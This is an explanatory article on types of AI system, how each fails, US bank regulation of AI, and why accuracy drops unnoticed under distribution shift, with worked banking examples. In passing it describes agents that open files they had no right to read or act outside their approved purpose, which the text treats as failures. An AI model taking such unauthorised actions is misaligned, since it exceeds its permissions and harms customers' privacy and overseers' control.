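# Types of AI system, how each fails, and why accuracy can fall unnoticed when conditions change

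## The four types of AI system and how to tell them apart

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that turns an input, such as a loan application or a typed question, into an output using a rule that a computer has worked out from examples. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule. Hospitals, banks and public agencies use AI systems to read X-rays, score applicants, predict demand, draft letters and, more recently, carry out whole office tasks. Because the examples come from the past, a system can become less accurate when conditions change. It still produces output in the same form, at the same speed and often with the same apparent confidence, so the drop in accuracy can go unnoticed.

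How a drop in accuracy looks, and how soon anyone could notice it, depends a good deal on what the system produces. Most AI products produce one of four things: a label, a forecast, new content, or a series of actions.

### What a trained model is

At the centre of such a system sits a model: a mathematical function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an output. Its behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers $\theta$, the parameters. A simple credit model may have twenty of them, a large language model (the kind behind chatbots) many billions. Training is the search for good values, and in the simplest case it runs like this:

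1. Someone collects examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, where $y_i$ is the true answer for input $x_i$. For loans, $x_i$ is an old application and $y_i$ records whether the borrower defaulted.
2. Someone picks a loss function $L$, which scores how bad an output is, given the true answer.
3. A computer adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

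After that the developers usually freeze $\theta$ and apply the function to inputs whose answers nobody has yet.

The examples come from a distribution, which is how often each kind of case, with its true answer, occurs in a given setting. A bank that lends mostly to farmers and a bank that lends mostly to students face different distributions, even if both use the same application form. A low average loss on past cases is good evidence about new cases only if the new ones come from roughly the same distribution. This condition can fail in several ways, and $f_\theta$ does not test for it, so a model trained on farmers' applications returns an ordinary-looking number for a student's application too.

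That number is typically a probability, or something that software derives from one. A classifier computes a probability for each class, and a cut-off turns the probabilities into a label. A forecaster may return a spread of possible values or only a summary of it. Training on squared error pushes the output towards the mean of the values that followed similar inputs, and training on absolute error pushes it towards their median. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An agent built on a language model uses the same loop, but the surrounding software also executes some of the text as commands.

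Probabilities are useful to the extent that they match what happens. Calibration is the name for that match: of the cases given 80%, 80% come true. For a yes-or-no outcome $Y$ and a model's probability $\hat p(X)$, it means

$$\Pr\big(Y=1 \mid \hat p(X)=p\big)=p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

If a model gives 1,000 applicants each a 5% chance of default and about 50 default, it is calibrated at that level. If 90 default, it isn't, even if it still ranks applicants in the right order. A model that gives every applicant the bank's average default rate is calibrated but doesn't help the bank choose between them. Calibration depends on both the model and the distribution of cases it is used on, so a model can lose calibration when the distribution changes, even if its parameters stay the same.

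Checking any of this requires the ground truth, the true answer against which to judge an output. It often arrives late, and sometimes never. In the first and longest phase of a language model's training, the "true answer" is whichever token came next in text that people had written, so a low loss in that phase shows that the model imitates such text well but doesn't show that a given sentence is true. Later phases reward answers that raters prefer or that pass automatic checks, which narrows the gap between imitating text and being truthful but doesn't close it.

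### Four outputs, four kinds of error

A classification system assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, usually with a score. A forecasting system estimates a future quantity or event, ideally with a range of uncertainty. A generative system produces new text, images, code or other content by sampling from a learned probability distribution. An agentic system pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through tools. A tool is any other software the system can operate, such as a payment interface or a customer database.

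| | Classification | Forecasting | Generative | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | One case: an application, a scan, a transaction | Past values, plus known facts such as the calendar | A prompt, often with documents that a search step adds | A goal, a set of tools, and the result of each earlier action |
| What comes out | One class from a fixed list, usually with a score | A future quantity or event, ideally with a range | New text, images, code or other content | A series of actions: look-ups, messages, payments, changes to records |
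| What counts as an error | A wrong class, or scores that don't match observed frequencies | A large gap between forecast and outcome, or ranges that miss too often | A false, unsupported or unsuitable statement, however fluent | A wrong end result, or a forbidden step on the way to a right one |
| Who or what acts on the output | A member of staff, or a fixed rule | A planner, or an ordering system | The reader | The system itself, with or without human approval |
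| When ground truth arrives | Minutes to years later; for rejected cases often never | When the forecast date passes | Often never, unless someone checks | Partly at once, partly weeks later, partly never |

The entry on agentic errors counts some runs as failures even though they end well. For example, an agent that opens a file it had no right to read has failed, even if it then helps the customer. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue for this view in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, where they define failure to include unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions and privacy breaches, as well as incorrect outcomes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, takes a similar view in a framework it issued to its examiners in November 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's guide to that framework, *The OCC’s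 Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), activity outside an agent's approved purpose may count as a control failure even where the result looks reasonable.

### Four systems in one bank

Take an imaginary bank that runs one system of each type.

The bank's loan-default classifier learned from eight years of loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted. Its inputs are the applicant's income, existing debts, repayment history and time in their present job. Its output is the probability $p$ that the applicant defaults within twelve months. If a repaid loan earns the bank \$1,000 and a default costs it \$9,000, lending is profitable on average when $1000(1-p) > 9000p$, or when $p$ is below 10%. So the bank approves applicants below 10% automatically and sends the rest to a loan officer. This threshold is right only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match actual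 default rates. If applicants scored at 8% default 14% of the time, the bank loses an average of \$400 on each of their loans, and the software reports no error. The bank has to wait a year for the ground truth, and gets it only for approved applicants, since nobody learns whether a rejected one would have repaid.

The cash-demand forecaster uses past withdrawals, weekdays, paydays and public holidays to estimate how much money customers will withdraw from each cash machine on each of the next seven days. For one machine on Friday, it might forecast \$80,000, with a 90% range of \$60,000 to \$110,000, and the logistics team decides how much to load. The actual total is known on Friday night, which makes this the easiest of the bank's systems to check. But when a machine runs empty, the bank records only what customers withdrew, not how much more they wanted, so the worst underestimates look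 smaller than they were.

The customer-service assistant is a language model with a search function over the bank's product documents. A customer types a question, the search finds relevant passages, and the model writes a reply. The assistant can't access accounts. A bad reply might give the wrong fee, leave out a condition, or correctly answer a question the customer didn't ask. The bank has no file of right answers to compare the replies with, and it usually learns of a bad one when a customer notices the error and complains.

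The dispute agent handles card payments that customers say they didn't make. It looks up the transaction, requests a fraud score, writes to the merchant for evidence, grants a provisional credit, files a claim with the card network and closes the case. Each step depends on the result of the previous one. The network's ruling, weeks later, shows whether the claim was sound, but not whether the agent credited the customer twice or sent her details to the wrong merchant.

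Who acts on an output can matter as much as the type of system. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) lists examples from the OCC's November framework, which sorts uses of AI into four illustrative risk tiers. Real-time credit decisioning is in the critical tier, and AI-assisted underwriting is one tier lower. The bank's default classifier could belong in either tier, because it effectively makes the decision for applicants under 10% and advises a loan officer on the others.

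### The types describe uses, not technologies

One language model could do all four jobs. Suppose a customer writes that a hotel has charged her twice. The model is classifying if the software accepts only "dispute", "fraud" or "fee query" as output and uses that label to forward her message. It is forecasting if it is given a year of weekly complaint counts and asked for next week's figure. It is generating if it drafts a reply to the customer, and it is an agent if it has access to the payment system and can find the duplicate charge and refund it. The model's parameters are the same in all four cases, but the software around it differs, as do the errors and the person who has to catch them.

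If a language model writes that it is 90% sure of a label, that figure is generated text, like the label itself, and may differ from the probability the model computed for the label. A bank shouldn't rely on either figure until someone has compared it with outcomes.

A product can also change type without a new model. GovCIO Media's *How AI System Behavior Shapes Oversight and Risk*, an opinion piece for public-sector technology managers, gives the example of a website chatbot. The chatbot stays generative while it only answers questions, even though customers see its replies without internal review. It begins to work as an agent once a developer connects it to systems that change accounts or trigger transactions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) draws the same lesson from the November framework, that a change in an agent's authority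 or access can alter its risk even when the underlying model stays the same. In the imaginary bank, letting the assistant waive small fees would look like a minor convenience but would move it into another column of the table.

Many products chain several types together. The dispute agent calls a classifier for its fraud score and generates text for its letters. Such a chain can produce errors even when each component seems to work on its own. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong. Pan and colleagues therefore define the system to include data, software, tools and human oversight as well as the model.

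### A short test for an unfamiliar product

Marketing names are a poor guide. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise readers to take claims of AI adoption with a pinch of salt, partly because no clear definition stands behind them. It is safer to look at each output that leaves the product and ask, in this order:

1. Does the product choose its next step in the light of what its last step did, and can those steps send messages, move money or change records? If so, it is agentic.
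2. Does someone use the output as a new piece of text, imagery or code? Then it is generative.
3. Could a person print the full list of possible answers before the product runs? Then it is a classification system.
4. Is the output a number or an event that time will reveal? Then it is a forecasting system.

Suppose a vendor sells hospitals a "sepsis agent". Every hour it reads a patient's vital signs and shows a score and either an alert or no alert, and a nurse decides what to do. This is a classification system, because it chooses between two fixed answers and doesn't write text or take actions. If the vendor adds a written summary to each alert, the summary is a generative component and needs its own checks. If an update lets the product order blood tests and then choose further tests based on the results, it becomes an agent.

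GovCIO Media instead distinguishes agents from generative systems by whether they start by themselves or wait for a prompt. This distinction is hard to apply consistently. The article classes an assistant that drafts content on a repeating schedule as generative, yet its comparison table lists schedules among the triggers for agents. What a system does after it starts seems a better criterion, because an agent that waits for a customer's complaint and then takes thirty steps does far more unprompted work than a newsletter tool that starts every Monday at nine.

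Human approval doesn't determine a system's type either. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) describes agentic AI, in common journalistic shorthand, as AI that can accomplish tasks with minimal human supervision. By that description, the dispute agent would stop being an agent if a clerk had to confirm each refund. It is more useful to record separately what the system does and how closely someone supervises it.

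### How official definitions divide the field

The best-known official definition of an AI system comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. Its 2023 revision describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence physical or virtual environments. Article 3(1) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act uses nearly the same words. The OECD added "content" in the 2023 revision to the three outputs listed in its 2019 version.

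This list resembles the four types but doesn't match them exactly. "Predictions" covers both labels and forecasts, and "content" corresponds to generative systems. "Decisions" aren't limited to agents, because a classifier with a cut-off can produce a single decision, such as refusing credit. The mismatch isn't a defect, since the definitions are meant to settle what counts as AI at all, and the words "such as" leave the list open. But the definitions are little help to a buyer who wants to know how a product will fail.

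US bank regulators' guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models, covers some of these types but not others. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance with a new text, issued as OCC Bulletin 2026-13 and the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", but it covers other AI models. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the word "complex" is new, and that the guidance now excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic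 rule-based software.

The guidance therefore covers the imaginary bank's default classifier and cash forecaster, but not its assistant or dispute agent. Sullivan & Cromwell explain that the agencies still want banks to apply their general risk management to tools outside its scope. Even for the tools it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than \$30 billion in assets.

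The line isn't always clear, because it is based on the kind of model, and one kind can have several uses. For example, a language model that only sorts complaints into three categories is a generative model used as a classifier. The bulletin doesn't say which side of the line it falls on.

In November the OCC partly filled the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, its framework for examiners. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the "Super Intelligence" in the bulletin's title is the OCC's term for technologies that US law had previously called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, creates no new requirements, and ranks uses by their possible consequences. One of its examples, also reported in National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, is that a simple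 rules-based agent that can start transactions might pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents, even though the agent may contain no trained model at all. Sorting systems by output therefore helps a bank predict how they are likely to fail, but the bank still has to assess separately how serious a failure would be.

According to the OCC (2026), the three agencies also promised in April to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Agencies use such requests to gather views before deciding whether to act, and the requests themselves make no rules. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* referred to the request only as a plan. The FDIC has since published its own request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns examinations of banks'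 information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The joint request had probably not appeared by the end of November 2026, though the only evidence is an apparent lack of press reports. A bank that needs to know can check the Federal Register, where US agencies publish such requests.

### Where the division blurs

The border between classification and forecasting is partly a convention. "Will this borrower default within a year?" is a question about the future with two possible answers, so the bank's classifier is also a kind of forecaster, and its predictions can't be checked until the outcome is known. Pan and colleagues group labels, scores and forecasts together as "predictive models", and treat interactive assistants, systems that control physical equipment, tool-using agents, and groups of agents that work together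 as separate types. Combining classifiers and forecasters is mathematically reasonable, since the same training procedure produces both, but a reason to keep them apart is that they fail differently. A classifier must place an unfamiliar case in one of its existing classes, whereas after a break in the data a forecaster's errors drift and its ranges are too narrow. Where a system could go under either heading, it makes sense to check for both kinds of failure.

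Some systems estimate a present quantity, such as the market value of a house or a patient's bone age from an X-ray, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. They behave much like forecasters, except that the true value already exists and a sale or a specialist can reveal it.

The OECD's list has a separate word for recommenders, which pick the films, products or job adverts that a person sees. Most of them estimate the probability that the user will click on or buy each item, which is classification, and then sort the items by that probability. The sorting adds a complication, because the system gets data only on items that it has shown. If it wrongly ranks an item too low to be shown, the item gets no clicks, and there is no data to correct the ranking. The bank has the same problem, on a smaller scale, with the applicants it rejects.

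Robots and self-driving vehicles are the hardest systems to classify under this scheme. A car classifies the shape ahead as a pedestrian, forecasts her path, and brakes. It acts in a series of steps towards a goal, so it fits the definition of an agentic system if brakes and steering count as tools. Pan and colleagues put such machines in a separate category, and there is a good argument for doing so. The dispute agent can pause for a clerk's approval and can usually reverse a mistaken credit the next day. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second, which leaves no time for a person to approve its braking.

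## Why accuracy can fall without any visible signal

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so its average loss at time $t$ depends only on the distribution $P_t$ that its cases come from:

$$\text{average loss}_t=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over inputs $x$ and their true answers $y$. If that average rises while $f_\theta$ stays the same, the inputs or their true answers must have changed. The main exception to $f_\theta$ staying the same is when a supplier replaces the model but keeps the product name. *The Six-Month Cliff*, a blog post for software engineers, warns buyers of language models about such updates.

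### Three ways the cases can change

The joint distribution of inputs and true answers, $P(x,y)$, splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

For the imaginary bank's default classifier, $P(x)$ is how often each kind of application arrives, and $P(y\mid x)$ is how often applicants of that kind default. In the other split, $P(y)$ is the overall default rate, and $P(x\mid y)$ is how common each kind of application is among defaulters and among repayers.

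| | What changes | What stays the same | Example | Does it show in the inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | The bank opens a branch near a university. More students apply, but students default as often as before | Yes |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | In an epidemic, more of a hospital's patients have flu, but flu has the same symptoms as before | Partly |
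| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$ | $P(x)$, in the pure case | Rents rise, and applicants with the same income and debts default more often | Not in the pure case |

The last column follows Solozobov's *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which uses "prior probability shift" for label shift and "real concept drift" for concept shift.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) adds to covariate shift the condition that the training data must have covered the kinds of input the model now receives. If the bank starts lending to shipowners and the training data included none, this condition fails, even if shipowners default as often as they always did.

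The three kinds can overlap. Label shift usually changes $P(y\mid x)$ too, since a cough is stronger evidence of flu during an epidemic than in July.

Sometimes only the recorded data change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. A faulty link between two database tables fills many users' activity counts with zeros. Those users are listening as much as ever, but the data make them look as if they had lost interest. In the training data, a zero belonged to an inactive user who was likely to leave, but now it often belongs to an active one. The fault has changed the relation between the recorded input and the true answer, although nothing outside the company's software has changed.

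### Sudden breaks and slow drift

Any of these changes can come quickly or slowly. A regime shift is an abrupt and lasting change in the process that generates the data, as when the largest employer in a town closes for good. In gradual drift, the process changes a little each month, for example as rents outpace wages. A four-day strike that empties the bank's cash machines is neither, because withdrawals soon return to normal. A yearly December peak is also neither, because a forecaster should have learned it from past Decembers.

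According to Solozobov, abrupt changes are easier to detect because they produce a sharp signal, whereas gradual ones can stay below a monitor's alarm threshold for a long time. But even an abrupt change can be detected only if someone is recording a quantity it affects.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, describes a stock-ranking model that failed while market volatility, the usual warning sign, stayed low. The model ranks up to 100 AI-linked US shares, and Sanderink scores it by the correlation between its ranking and the ranking of later returns, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. For 90-day returns, the yearly average correlation fell to about −0.07 in 2021, when many investors were buying "meme stocks", and to about zero in 2024. A rule based on the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, was no better than chance at separating the model's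 bad days from its good ones. For 20-day returns, the median correlation stayed at about 0.09 through 2023, so a manager who followed only the shorter horizon might have missed the 2021 failure. These results come from a simulation on past data. In its final test period, the model also fell below the minimum correlation set in advance, so the failures may be partly due to a weak model rather than a changed market.

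### Why nothing looks wrong

A carpenter applies for a loan a month after local building work has stopped. His form shows a good income, few debts and six years in the same job, all still true. Every field is in its normal range, so the form passes the software's input checks. The model then does the same arithmetic as for every other applicant and returns a default risk of 2%.

The 2% means that about one in fifty past borrowers with similar forms defaulted in the eight years of loans in the training data. It doesn't measure how sure the model is about this carpenter, and it contains no information about the building trade this month. Garg and colleagues point to earlier tests in which neural networks that were calibrated on their original data were rarely calibrated on data from a new source. On inputs far from the training data, some classifiers give a wrong class a score close to 100%.

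The bank's IT department checks whether the service responds, how long it takes and how often it crashes. The carpenter's request took 40 milliseconds and returned a well-formed answer, so the dashboard counts it as a success. *The Six-Month Cliff* describes a similar case, in which a chatbot recommends a product its owner discontinued three months earlier. Response times and error rates are normal, and the server returns the standard web code for success.

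The error can be seen only by comparing the prediction with the true answer, which comes late. Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its outcome the "blind period". In card fraud this lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make, and in medicine it can last months or years. Leest and colleagues note that a subscriber counts as lost only after a spell of inactivity. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) adds that in hospitals true answers can also be expensive to obtain or need a person's judgement, so waiting isn't always enough.

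### A worked example: default risk doubles

Suppose the classifier gives 80% of the bank's borrowers a default risk of 2% and the other 20% a risk of 10%. The bank expects $0.8\times 2\%+0.2\times 10\%=3.6\%$ of all borrowers to default. Then the economy worsens, and every borrower's real risk doubles, to 4% in the larger group and 20% in the smaller. The same kinds of people apply, with the same incomes and debts, so this is a pure concept shift.

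| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with a score of 2% | 80% | 80% |
| Borrowers with a score of 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Average score | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Actual default rate | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| AUC | 0.684 | 0.692 |
| Average profit per loan | \$640 | \$280 |

The profit figures are based on the bank's earlier terms (a gain of \$1,000 on a repaid loan and a loss of \$9,000 on a default) and on the assumption that the loan officer approves all the applicants at 10%. The bank expected to break even on these applicants but now loses an average of \$1,000 on each.

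AUC, short for "area under the curve", is one of the most common quality measures for classifiers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only two possible scores the formula is short:

$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12\,(1+a-b)$$

where $a$ is the share of defaulters who have the higher score and $b$ is the share of repayers who do. Before the change, $a=0.020/0.036=0.556$ and $b=0.180/0.964=0.187$. Afterwards $a$ is still 0.556, since defaults have doubled in both groups. But $b$ falls to $0.160/0.928=0.172$, because proportionally more of the high-score group have stopped repaying. The AUC therefore rises slightly, from 0.684 to 0.692. It depends only on the order of the scores, and the order is still right. A bank that judged the model by AUC alone would conclude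 that it had improved, even with every outcome in hand.

If the bank makes 10,000 loans a month and judges default after 12 months, it will make another 120,000 before it has complete results for the first month's loans. It will expect about 4,300 of those 120,000 to default, but about 8,600 will. Profit will be \$360 lower per loan, or about \$43 million in total.

When the first month's results arrive, the problem is obvious. The bank expected 360 defaults and finds about 720. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation of that count is only about 18, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The doubling goes unnoticed for a year because the results take that long to arrive.

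A careful bank would check before the full year is up, since many borrowers who default miss a payment in the first few months. Comparing these early arrears with those of previous years' borrowers at the same point in their loans would considerably shorten the time before the bank could notice a fall in accuracy. Sanderink tested a similar idea on the stock-ranking model. A monitor that used part of each prediction's outcome raised the alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than one that used a slow average of complete results.

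### Two worlds that look the same

Better monitoring of the inputs wouldn't have helped the bank. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows why with an extreme case in which the words "cat" and "dog" swap meanings overnight, while the photographs a classifier receives stay the same. All the correct answers flip, but nobody could detect the change from the photographs alone.

The general argument takes three steps:

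1. A monitor without access to true answers computes its alarm from the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and from the model's outputs. The outputs are themselves functions of the inputs, so the alarm depends on the inputs alone.
2. In a pure concept shift, the inputs have the same distribution as before.
3. The alarm therefore goes off with the same probability in both worlds. If the monitor gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet months, it also detects the shift in 5% of the months after it happens.

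More complicated statistics don't escape this, because step 1 covers every possible calculation. Sanderink states the result in a form that also covers impure cases:

$$\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{shift})-\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no shift})\;\le\;\delta_N$$

Here $\delta_N$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the distribution of a batch of $N$ inputs has changed. A pure concept shift has $\delta_N=0$, which means the distribution of the whole batch stays the same, including how the inputs move together. If share prices start to rise and fall in unison, a monitor could in principle detect the change, even if each share on its own behaves as before.

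A visible change in the inputs doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen either. Suppose the share of applicants with a 10% score rises from 20% to 21.3%. If this is a covariate shift, applicants with a given score still default at the same rate, and the overall default rate rises from 3.6% to 3.7%. But a label shift that doubled the default rate to 7.2% would produce the same 21.3%, since $0.072\times0.5556+0.928\times0.1867\approx0.213$. The applications alone can't show which shift has happened. More generally, Garg and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the kind of shift, nobody can work out a classifier's accuracy from old labelled data and new unlabelled data, and that no single method of estimating it works for all kinds of shift.

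Leest and colleagues measured how far a wrong assumption can throw off an estimate of a model's performance. They estimated the F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. A method that assumes covariate shift was off by 0.01 when activity counts fell because users' behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 when they fell because of a database fault. In the second case, assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error of 0.09.

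Several experiments have reproduced the limit. Sanderink pooled a model's uncertainty scores over 10,000 images. The pooled score detected artificial distortions with an AUC of 0.955, but its AUC was exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed. Solozobov introduced artificial shifts into a set of about 590,000 payment transactions. His monitor detected every covariate shift and every mixed shift, but no concept shift that left the inputs unchanged. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a pure concept shift did not change any indirect measure of model quality.

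The results of these experiments were nearly inevitable, because the researchers held the inputs fixed and the monitors had only the inputs to work with. The experiments don't show how often real shifts leave the inputs unchanged. A recession will usually change who applies for loans as well as who repays them, and a monitor may detect the change in applicants. Changes in fraud are harder to detect. Solozobov notes that fraudsters adapt their methods while matching the statistical profile of legitimate transactions, so their success depends partly on keeping $\delta_N$ small.

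Methods that track accuracy without true answers have to rely on an assumption. One common method assumes the model's own probabilities are correct and computes the expected error rate from them. For the bank, this gives a default rate of 3.6% both before and after the doubling. Solozobov objects that this method tends to overestimate performance just when the relation between inputs and answers has changed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adds that monitors that use no true answers can guarantee a limit on false alarms only by assuming something about the model's calibration. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their label-free monitor detects harmful shifts, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true answers. Such assumptions can be reasonable in a particular hospital or bank, but the unlabelled data can't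 confirm them.

### Changes that do no harm

The data can also change without any loss of accuracy. Suppose the bank advertises to riskier customers, and the mix moves from 80/20 to 60/40. Any sensible test for shift would detect such a large change in the inputs. The average score rises to $0.6\times2\%+0.4\times10\%=5.2\%$, and 5.2% of the borrowers default. The bank earns less per loan, but the model's probabilities are as accurate as before.

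Whether a shift does harm also depends on the model. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) gives an example in which the same change in the data leaves one classifier unaffected and makes another fail completely. This can happen because a model that puts no weight on an input gives the same scores however that input changes.

Engineers often monitor the inputs instead of accuracy because they have nothing better. Leest and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that measures of the inputs correlate weakly with actual losses of performance. They note that a database fault that wipes out a whole group of columns might do little damage, while a short delay in updating one important column could do a lot. False alarms can also cause unnecessary retraining and lead staff to ignore the next alarm.

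### How often models get worse with age

The most quoted figure comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They applied four standard model types (penalised linear regression, random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network) to each of 32 datasets, giving 128 model-dataset pairs. The models predicted temperature and humidity in Basel, examination delays at four outpatient facilities of one hospital, departure delays at 15 US airports, and next-day closing prices for 11 US shares.

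For each pair they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one they picked a random date $t_0$, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from $dT$ days later. The outcome was the ratio of the later mean squared error (MSE) to the error at the time of training:

$$E_{\text{rel}}(dT)=\frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+dT)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}$$

A ratio of 1 means no loss, and a ratio of 2 means the squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues kept only pairs that worked well at the start, and they chose datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted. They report degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. The error grew slowly in some pairs, while in others it stayed low for a year or more and then rose sharply. In another group, the typical error stayed low while the worst quarter of errors grew, which could mislead anyone who follows only the average.

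The 91% is hard to interpret because the article gives no cut-off for what counts as degradation. Under the heading of gradual degradation, it shows two pairs whose errors, according to the text, stayed virtually unchanged for several years. The 32 datasets come from only four fields, and 15 of them record flight delays. Some of the losses on share prices may occur simply because a random forest can't predict a price above the highest one in its training data. The design excludes abrupt changes such as regime shifts, so the result applies only to gradual ageing.

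When a model's parameters are fixed, its expected error changes only if the joint distribution of inputs and targets changes. A lasting rise in error therefore means that the data changed, even if a plot of the target looked smooth. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but doesn't fully explain. Taken literally, that can't be right, but their evidence supports the narrower claim that models differ widely in how sensitive they are to small changes. On one dataset, the neural network began to fail after a year, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout.

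Other measurements come from single applications. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), the technical supplement to an investigation by the health news site STAT, rebuilt commercial approaches to predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and tested them on a public set of hospital records. Some of the models got worse over time. In the worst case, the AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, leaving the model ranking patients hardly better than chance. Unlike the bank's classifier, it had lost the order of its scores as well as their meaning. Sanderink's stock-ranking model is a later example, also of a single system. Together, these measurements don't establish a rate at which AI systems in general lose accuracy.

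### What the 91% figure measured

People nevertheless cite the 91% figure as if it applied to ML models in general. NannyML, which makes software for monitoring models, published *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* in April 2023. The article describes the experiment fairly, but its headline omits the restriction to 128 pairs. AIMultiple, a technology research site, states that "91% of ML models suffer from model drift", which omits the same restriction and replaces loss of accuracy with "drift", a word that many readers take to mean a change in the data.

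The same percentage now appears in claims about language models. *The Six-Month Cliff* asserts that 91% of language models in production show measurable changes in behaviour within 90 days, citing "industry data". Verma, in *Your LLM Is Lying to You Silently*, attributes the figure to the monitoring vendor InsightFinder and says that nobody has independently verified the method, but still presents the figure as a fact in the opening lines.

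The study by Vela and colleagues can't support the claim. They didn't test language models or systems in production, didn't use a 90-day window, and measured the squared error of numerical predictions, which has no direct equivalent for a chatbot's replies. The vendor may have its own data. The identical percentage makes it more likely that someone took the number from the study and applied it to a new subject, but this is a guess. A buyer who sees the figure in a sales presentation should ask which models the vendor tested, on what tasks, and how large a change had to be to count.

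It can be hard to tell whether a language model is getting better or worse. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes James Zou of Stanford University, who co-wrote a 2023 study of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He found it "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving or declining, partly because "better" is subjective. OpenAI said that GPT-4 outperformed its predecessors on the company's own tests but hadn't published results for every update.

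## Classification systems: confident labels for unfamiliar cases

A classifier has to assign even an unfamiliar case to one of its known classes, unless it was built with another option. It often does so with high confidence because of how it calculates its scores.

### From input to action

Suppose the imaginary bank uses a neural network to sort customers' messages into "dispute", "fraud" and "fee query". The software works in five steps:

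1. **Input.** It converts the words of the message into numbers.
2. **Features.** The inner layers of the network combine these into features, which are quantities that training has made useful for telling the three classes apart.
3. **Scores.** The last layer adds up the features with different weights for each class. The three totals are called logits, and each can be any number, positive or negative.
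4. **Probabilities.** A formula called softmax turns the logits into percentages.
5. **Action.** If the highest percentage is at least 90%, the software forwards the message to that team. Otherwise a clerk reads it.

For logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, softmax gives class $k$ the probability

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of (4, 1, 0) become 54.6, 2.7 and 1 after exponentiation. They add up to 58.3, so "dispute" gets 54.6/58.3, or 94%, and the software forwards the message.

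Now suppose a woman writes that her husband has died and asks the bank to close his account. None of the three classes fits, but softmax still divides 100% among them. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the percentages unchanged, so logits as low as (−6, −9, −10) also give "dispute" 94%.

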